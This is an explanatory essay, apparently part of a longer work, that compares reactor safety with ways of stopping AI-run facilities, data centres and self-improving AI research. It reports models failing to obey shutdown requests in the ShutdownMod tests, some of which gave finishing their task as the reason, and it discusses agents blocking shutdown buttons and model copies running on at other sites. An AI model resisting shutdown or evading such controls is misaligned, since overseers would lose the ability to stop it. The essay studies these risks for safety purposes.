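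Cutting the power to a humanoid robot creates a new hazard. "It can fall over and crush you," said Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Spring-applied brakes in the joints keep the legs from folding, but the robot still topples with its joints locked.

Digit 5, a humanoid warehouse robot from the US company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If a robot of that height locked its joints and behaved like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, a lean of 1° would grow to 10° in about a second. Its head would hit the floor at:

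√(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 metres a second

That is about 26 km/h, and anyone within 1.8 metres could be hit. A real robot would bend and slide, so these figures are rough.

Agility Robotics unveiled its humanoid robot Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If someone gets too close, a separate safety controller makes the robot move around them, stop or lower itself into a sitting position. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the company's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, presents this as an advance on robots that simply switch off. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80-kilogram robot first tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

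These are the companies' own descriptions, and customers will not get early access to Digit 5 until 2027. Sitting down first is in effect a category 1 stop. Once seated, the robot needs no power to hold its position, but sitting down requires working legs, a charged battery and a computer that can still track the robot's orientation. The isolation valves at Fukushima had the same limitation. A backup battery would let the robot sit down if the main supply failed, but it would not help with a broken knee or a fault in the balancing software.

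The safety controller's independence also matters. Nvidia, which supplies the safety platform for Digit 5, told Mint that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often, and that its software lets both run together. This may well allow better decisions than a simple switch, because the safety functions can account for what the robot is doing. But the more the two share, the harder it is to show that one fault can't disable both.

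### Standards for robots that balance

The new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, does not settle this question. ISO (2025) published Part 1, which covers the robot itself, in February 2025, replacing the 2011 edition. It states the requirements for safety-related control functions much more explicitly and adds cybersecurity. Part 2, which covers installing robots in a workplace, now includes guidance on robots that work alongside people, previously a separate document. Part 1 doesn't apply to robots made before its publication or to places open to the public.

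When ISO proposed a further standard, it explained that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. A third standard, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. None of the three therefore fully covered humanoid robots in factories.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the project was approved in May 2025 and that publication is planned for about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. When Agility launched Digit 5, a committee was still reviewing the draft, and ISO's members had yet to vote on it. If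 both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on general sale several months before the standard is published.

The experts also need an agreed way to measure how close a robot is to falling. The Robot Report describes a working group of more than 60 people, led by Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International, that called for measures of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls. Even the finished standard will have a limited scope, since ISO's committee draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out homes, hospitals and nuclear environments.

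## Could a facility run by AI be stopped without relying on its controller?

An AI system running a plant has to act through valves, motors and breakers, and some of the plant's protections act on the same equipment directly. Those protections would work the same way whether the controller was a person, an ordinary computer or an AI system. A data center that runs AI is a harder case, because its designers put most of their effort into keeping it running.

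### Protections outside the control computer

The simplest example is a spring-loaded relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in a vessel is high enough to push it open. The valve isn't wired to a controller, so a controller can't hold it closed. The valve shuts again when the pressure drops, so it limits the pressure but doesn't shut down the plant.

A mechanical overspeed trip shuts down a machine, usually a turbine, that spins too fast. In the classic design, a spring holds a small weight inside the turbine shaft. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the speed, so at 110% of normal speed it is 21% higher, enough to overcome the spring. The weight moves outward and knocks a latch, which releases the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open. Springs then close the valves, which stay closed until someone resets the latch.

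Many newer turbines instead use electronic speed sensors with voting logic, partly because fully testing the mechanical trip requires running the turbine too fast. The sensors are easier to test, but they may make the protection depend on software again.

A hardwired trip uses switches and relays with no program to change. For example, a pressure switch can cut the current that holds a fuel valve open. New software in the control computer can't affect this circuit, although a person can bypass it with a jumper wire.

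These devices respond only to hazards their designers anticipated. A relief valve can't detect a contaminated product, so an AI controller could do harm without triggering any of them. It could also make the protections operate more often than they should. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips more often too, and its protection system has to work each time.

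### Separating safety from control

IEC 61511, an international standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities, distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which detects dangerous conditions and brings the plant to a safe state. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the control system can't disable both. Designers who want the two to share equipment have to show that the sharing doesn't undermine the safety function.

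The standard grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. A function at level 1 must fail less than once in 10 demands, at level 2 less than once in 100, and at level 3 less than once in 1,000. Designers can assume that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless they build it to the same standard as the safety system. The same limit would apply to an AI controller, however good its record.

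The controller still affects the overall risk because it influences how often the plant needs protecting. Suppose a safety function fails once in 1,000 demands. If the controller causes a dangerous upset once every ten years, an upset gets past the safety function about once in 10,000 years. If the controller causes one upset a year, an upset gets past the same safety function about once in 1,000 years.

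### Triton: malware in a safety system

Most modern safety systems are themselves computers. In 2017, attackers moved through the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant to a computer that engineers used to program the safety system. From there they installed malware, now known as Triton, on some of the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but the staff had left the switches in the position that allowed it.

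The attack came to light because some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, as a fail-safe design should. But the discovery was partly luck, because malware that didn't trigger that fault could have stayed in place and disabled the protection when the plant needed it.

The plant had separate control and safety systems, as IEC 61511 intends, but both could be reached from the same network. An AI controller with access to engineering tools might reach the safety system in a similar way, especially if its owner also used it for maintenance. Turning the key and removing it would block that access. There is also good reason to keep some protections that nobody can program, such as relief valves, because they can't be altered over a network.

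### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

In their joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method exists for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. They therefore suggest relying on the equipment around it, since even an unexpected failure may do no harm if a conventional system keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range. They also advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, and expect AI to be very hard to justify where a failure would have severe consequences. The paper sets no requirements and is not formal guidance.

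Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology, according to its 2024 policy paper. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned, recommends starting with AI that has "limited control" before attempting full autonomy. One of its examples is an AI component whose outputs have hard limits. Another is an AI system that can trip a plant, with a conventional system or an operator as backup.

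Adelard also considers cases in which conventional equipment can't check whether the AI is behaving correctly. A simpler AI model, or a set of fixed rules, could then block the AI's decisions. This probably provides weaker separation than a pressure switch, because both models might fail in the same situation.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions. It looked at AI for inspecting welds and handling waste, not for controlling reactors, and concluded that the wider system often needs its own protection in case the AI fails. Regulators have also begun to consider AI closer to the reactor. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports on an international exercise that examined a mock safety case for AI in real-time plant monitoring.

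The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024 and found them "generally sufficient" for AI. But NRC slides on the review list eight possible gaps, including "implied manual actions", which are rules written on the assumption that a person will do something. Another gap, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is that some guidance aims to keep control rooms habitable but might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead if no one works there.

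Stephen Saunders, a communications analyst, argues in an opinion piece for Fierce Network that the NRC made a "fundamental category error" by treating AI as ordinary software, because AI learns, changes and fails differently. He credits the agency with now funding research on these problems. His objection is strongest for AI that keeps learning or forms part of a protection system, and weaker where a hardwired trip limits what the AI can do, because the trip works the same way however the AI has changed.

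### A data center is built to keep running

When the power fails, a reactor's control rods drop, but a data center switches to backup supplies. Batteries immediately power the servers until diesel generators are ready, and the generators can then run for as long as they have fuel.

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, grades them in four tiers:

| Tier | Main requirement |
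|---|---|
| I | Dedicated cooling, battery backup and a generator |
| II | Spare components, such as extra pumps and generators |
| III | Staff can take any component out of service without shutting down the servers |
| IV | The servers keep running through any single equipment failure, with no break in cooling |

A data center at the top of this scale usually has two complete power paths to each server, either of which can power it alone. Stopping a server therefore means opening the breakers on both paths, whereas opening either of the Westinghouse trip breakers is enough to shut down the reactor. If each breaker independently has a 1% chance of sticking closed, the chance of failing to cut the power is about 2% for the server, compared with 0.01% for two breakers in series.

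Many data centers have an emergency power-off button, mainly to protect firefighters and anyone receiving an electric shock. It cuts both grid and battery power. In a typical design, pressing it sends current to shunt trips, which open the breakers, so the button needs power to work. People have pressed these buttons by mistake, and many operators leave them out where the electrical code allows it.

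The chips protect themselves from overheating. A processor slows down when its sensors read too high a temperature. If it keeps heating up, a circuit signals the power supply to switch off, and software running on the chip can't override the signal. How soon this happens after cooling fails depends on how much heat the coolant can absorb.

Take a rack of AI chips that uses 130 kilowatts and has 50 kilograms of water in its cooling loop. If the water keeps circulating but can no longer release its heat, it warms at:

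130,000 / (50 × 4,186) ≈ 0.62°C per second

It would therefore warm by 30°C in about 48 seconds. If the chips cut their power use to a tenth, the same rise would take about 8 minutes. If the pump failed too, only the small amount of water next to the chips could absorb their heat, so they would overheat much sooner. The pumps often need battery power as well, because a generator can take ten seconds or more to start.

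Unlike a reactor, the rack has no decay heat. Its chips stop producing heat once the power is off, so being off is a safe state for the data center itself.

### What happens when a data center leaves the grid

A data center may depend very little on the grid, as an incident in the US showed on 10 July 2024. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains that a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line, and automatic equipment disconnected the line and tried several times to reconnect it. This caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The data centers' own equipment switched them to backup power, which took about 1,500 MW of load off the grid without any utility disconnecting it.

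Most of this load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third dip. Many data centers count voltage dips and switch to backup power after a certain number, typically three in a minute. They then stay on backup until staff reconnect them by hand, which in this case took hours.

NERC's review doesn't name the state, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, places the event in the utility Dominion's service area. The Data Center Dynamics headline *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* overstates the danger. According to NERC, neither the frequency nor the voltage rose to a risky level, though operators had to lower the voltage.

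A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data center load switched to backup power after a fault on another line in Dominion's area. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports preliminary findings that the first 2,970 MW to switch raised the grid's voltage, and that about a minute later the high voltage caused roughly 1,100 MW more to disconnect. Each data center was protecting its own equipment, and their combined response made the disturbance worse.

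PJM officials think data centers disconnect too readily. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to propose its first standards for such loads by the end of 2026, and rules on staying connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027.

Texas has a law on disconnecting large loads, which took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). The text of Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) contains two relevant powers:

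- Utilities must be able to cut the supply to customers connected directly to the transmission grid when they have to impose outages. This covers customers connected after 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Any equipment needed has to be in place before the customer connects.
- In an emergency, the grid operator can have sites with substantial backup generation either run their generators or reduce their demand. This generally applies to new or expanded sites of 75 MW or more.

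Both powers exist to protect the grid, and the second explicitly lets a site keep computing on its own generators. To stop the computing, someone would also have to cut the backup supplies.

### Permission that expires

Some researchers have proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid license. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the chip stores a digitally signed license that the seller or a regulator renews periodically. If the license expires, the chip stops or slows down. This resembles a de-energize-to-trip circuit because cutting the connection eventually leads to a stop, without anyone having to send a shutdown command that the controller might block.

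The same principle could apply to the power supply. Someone outside would have to keep renewing a signal that holds a large switch closed, and a spring would open the switch if the signal stopped. Each power path would need its own switch between the backup supplies and the servers. Otherwise the batteries would take over.

A stop needs something to start it, a force to carry it out and a way of staying stopped, as described at the beginning for reactors. The options for a data center compare as follows:

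| Method | What starts it | What carries it out | What keeps it stopped | Who could bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid disconnection | The utility | The utility's breaker | Nothing, once backup power starts | The site's owner, with generators and fuel |
| Emergency power-off | A person at the button | Current to the breakers | Breakers that someone has to reset | Anyone who can disconnect the button |
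| Chip thermal trip | Heat | The chip's power supply, on a signal | Nothing, once the chip has cooled | Possibly the manufacturer, by changing the limits |
| Expiring chip license | No renewal | Circuits in the chip | The lack of a valid license | Anyone who steals the signing key or defeats the chip's security |
| Expiring power permission | No renewal | A spring in the switch | The lack of a signal | An electrician who wires around the switch |

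The two expiring permissions work best in theory, but how long a permission should last is a difficult trade-off. Suppose a license lasts 24 hours and the chip renews it every hour. A fault in the renewal service would have to last at least 23 hours before any chip stopped. But if the licensor refused renewals because an AI system was behaving dangerously, the chips would also run for another 23 to 24 hours. A five-minute license would allow a much faster stop, but even a brief network fault could shut down the whole site.

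The harm from a needless stop depends on the work the facility is doing. A training run that saves its progress every half hour would lose at most half an hour of computing, plus the time needed to restart. If the data center runs the AI that controls a chemical plant, stopping the data center also removes the plant's controller, and the plant's own safety system then has to bring the plant to a safe state without it.

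A shared licensing service could also disrupt the grid. If one fault stopped the chips in many data centers, several thousand megawatts of demand could disappear at once, as in July 2026. Giving chips different expiry times would spread out the loss, but some chips would then run longer after a real decision to stop.

Supporters value a check that doesn't depend on the data center's owner or on the AI system itself. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, argued publicly in 2025 against building any kind of kill switch into them. Its main objection was that hackers or hostile governments could exploit one. The company also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that someone else can turn off, but the objection is reasonable. The Triton attackers succeeded by reaching the computer that programmed the safety system, and a licensor's signing key would be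 an even more valuable target. Whoever controlled the key could stop other people's computers or keep a dangerous system running. If several organizations had to approve each renewal, it would be harder to keep a dangerous system running, but any one of them could cause a stop.

None of these methods prevents the work from moving to another site. A reactor's chain reaction can't continue elsewhere after a scram, but an AI model is a set of files, and a copy can run wherever there are enough suitable chips. Many operators set up their services to switch to a second site if the first fails, so stopping one data center may start the same model in another. A large training run is harder to move because few sites have tens of thousands of closely connected chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. An expiring license would have to cover most of the chips that can run a finished model,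 and chips already sold without such a license would remain usable for years.

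## Do AI systems have any self-limiting feedback like a reactor's?

Somebody could bypass every method of stopping a data center described above, and a copy of the model might keep running elsewhere. A limit inside the AI system itself, or inside the research that produces better systems, would avoid both problems. Reactors have limits like this in Doppler feedback and the expansion of a hot core. These protect the reactor because they meet four conditions:

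1. The dangerous quantity drives the response, as rising power does when it heats the fuel.
2. The response acts faster than the hazard grows.
3. The response is strong enough, unlike the fuel's feedback at Chernobyl.
4. The controller can't remove it.

The test applies to two hazards in AI. One is AI research that speeds itself up, because better systems help build better ones. The other is a single system that pursues its task too far or does not stop when told to.

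### When AI speeds up AI research

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. How fast such systems would improve depends on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

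yearly increase in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, measured by how little computing it takes to reach a given performance. L is the amount of research labour, λ is the return to research effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g. If AI systems do the research, and their useful labour grows in proportion to A, then A can replace L:

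g = k × A^(λ−β)

The constant k sets the starting speed. If λ − β is −0.2, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.2), which cuts it to about 63%. If λ − β is positive, growth speeds up instead. The table assumes that A starts out growing fast enough to triple in a year:

| λ − β | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in A | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
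| −0.2 | 63% of the original | 2.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| +0.2 | 158% of the original | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

In the last row, A would become infinite after about four and a half years, so in practice some other limit would constrain its growth before then.

Even the first row describes much weaker protection than a reactor has. Feedback at EBR-II brought fission power close to zero, while diminishing returns only slow the growth of A, which still rises a hundredfold in about seven years.

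### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. By their figures, if the computing used for training stays the same, raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research should eventually yield about 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

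Their rough estimate of the actual gain in productivity is 9% per point of capability. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four. At this rate, each point of capability leads to about 0.6 of another.

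Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7% if they instead use another estimate they list, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and keep their other assumptions unchanged. The loop would then already be sustaining itself. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

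Other evidence points to steep diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, to robots that help with a harvest but pick only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder reports on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, had six AI models try to improve a late, highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions.

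In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Forecasts vary widely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, experts surveyed in 2025 gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

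### A reproduction number and a delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the same loop in terms much closer to reactor physics. Its reproduction number, R, is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives testing and makes it into the next system counts. When R is above 1, small improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, their effects fade.

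The time between an improvement and its effect on later research limits the speed, much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. However much effort goes into research, an improvement's effect can't grow faster than:

maximum growth rate = ln(R) / delay

If R is 1.5, the effect takes at least ten months to double with a six-month delay, but could double in about seven weeks with a one-month delay. In a reactor, the fuel determines how long delayed neutrons take to appear, but an AI company has a strong incentive to shorten its development cycle, and its AI systems may help it do so.

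In Burtsev's model, increasing difficulty eventually pushes R back below 1 unless a breakthrough opens up new ideas. But R can fall too late. In his fastest scenario, AI goes from broad competence to far beyond it in less than six months, and R is still above 1 at that point. He chose the numbers to illustrate different outcomes, not to predict dates.

Several companies can also together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. Suppose each of two labs has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's published results. Their combined R is 1.1. Similarly, two subcritical pieces of uranium can become critical when brought together.

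### Compute, power and human review

A shortage of chips, electricity or people could slow AI research even if ideas stayed easy to find. Burtsev treats chips and power as a limit on which systems a company can run. In his example, the limit makes no difference if capacity is eight times what the first broadly competent system needs, but it delays the later, more capable systems if capacity is only twice what that first system needs.

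Such a ceiling works more like a mechanical stop on a control rod than like feedback, and the owner can raise it by buying more equipment. Better AI can also earn the money for that equipment, which creates another loop that speeds up progress instead of limiting it. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which daily AI spending for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August.

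Outsiders can impose limits that an AI company can't remove so easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 US data center projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But that opposition doesn't necessarily grow as AI gets more dangerous, so it fails the first condition.

Human review looks more promising, because a faster AI produces more work to check and the queue should slow it down. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code:

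| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. When people did review a change, they more often approved it without a comment. The company handed much of the checking to software rather than let the review queue limit its output.

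He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the company may have lost little by doing this. They caution that such measures miss many kinds of defect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found less human review where there was more evidence of automation. But the gap between AI-written and other code disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so differences between contributors may explain it.

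A company could make review a real limit by blocking every change until a person approves it. That would work like a scram interlock, but managers under pressure would have the same reasons to bypass it as the factory workers described earlier.

### Building limits into an AI system's goals

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a single AI system limit itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, proposed a "quantilizer", which starts with a trusted range of actions, such as trades that human traders might make, and picks at random from, for example, the best 1% of them instead of looking for the best possible action.

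This limits how much more likely a disastrous action can become. If one trade in a million from the trusted range would cause a crash, choosing from the top 1% raises the chance to at most one in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. But the risk adds up with repeated choices, and over 10,000 such trades, the chance of at least one crash could reach 63%.

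*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted range of actions would come from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision-makers that tend to seek power under many possible goals, so choosing less aggressively may not prevent power-seeking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on how hard a system optimizes, because they would make it worse at everything it does.

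That paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. A system trained this way gets no credit for results beyond a short horizon, so it has less reason to develop long schemes. This suits bounded tasks, but some useful work depends on long plans.

Another idea is to make the system want to be shut down. If it escaped control, it would then have a reason to switch itself off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that shows the difficulty, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains. Suppose an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, block it or press it, with these chances of shutdown:

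| Action | Chance of shutdown | Average value if running is worth 10 and shutdown 4 | Average value if running is worth 10 and shutdown 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the button | 10% | **9.4** | 10.2 |
| Leave it alone | 50% | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Press it | 90% | 4.6 | **11.8** |

Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will block the shutdown button, and one that prefers shutdown will press it. The second agent is safer in one respect, but it would keep causing spurious trips and might misbehave to make someone else shut it down. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a long time and a short time.

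Thorstad doubts that the problem is this hard. His dog wants to eat things it finds but drops them when asked, so an agent might likewise want to continue only until someone tells it to stop. He also argues that designs meant to solve the problem make AI systems perform worse, and that the evidence doesn't yet justify this loss of performance.

### How reliably do trained systems stop?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the kind of work. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%. In sessions taken from real software development, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models' output gave finishing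 the task first as the reason for not complying.

Behaviour also changed with the setup. Without the check, one model's failure rate on the same kind of work rose from zero to 23%. Some models that nearly always obeyed genuine requests to stop also stopped when they found a fake one in a file.

A rate of 0.8% is 8,000 failures per million requests, while the estimate for automatic scrams at Westinghouse plants is 22 per million. The figures measure different things, because an operator could still end an AI program from outside when it ignores a request. But they show why a trained habit of stopping shouldn't be the only protection.

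Doppler feedback comes from the fuel's composition, whereas all these goal designs work only if training succeeded. An owner can also remove the limit with further training, and an AI system that builds its own successor could leave it out.

| Possible limit | Does the hazard drive it? | Is it fast enough? | Is it strong enough? | Who could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas getting harder to find | Yes | Unknown | Perhaps for now, but it only slows growth | Whoever finds a new approach, including an AI system |
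| Compute and power | Only if better systems need more | Yes, if capacity is already short | Until capacity grows | The owner, by buying more |
| Human review | Yes, through the queue | Yes, if changes have to wait | Only if reviewers check carefully | The owner, by automating it |
| Limits in the system's goals | Only if training makes it so | Yes, if training worked | Varies with the model and setting | The owner, or an AI system that trains others |

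### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

Reactor physics is most useful as a guide to what to measure. In Burtsev's model, R can rise above 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so benchmark scores alone may reveal this too late. An AI company could measure the effect of a small change, as was done at EBR-II, by giving randomly chosen research teams a slightly better model and measuring how much more they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish related figures, including how much they spend on each research input and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

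Unlike temperature feedback in a reactor, a low R does not directly limit harm. Heat damages a reactor core, so feedback that limits the temperature also limits the damage. An AI system can do harm at its present level of ability, even if research has nearly stopped. Progress could also speed up in programming and mathematics while other abilities lag behind, so a single number could obscure the change that matters.

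The limits on AI research are also less stable than those in a reactor. AI researchers, and increasingly the systems they build, work on whatever is slowing progress most, whether that is a shortage of compute, a queue of unreviewed code or a lack of new ideas. A reactor contains nothing comparable that works to weaken Doppler feedback.
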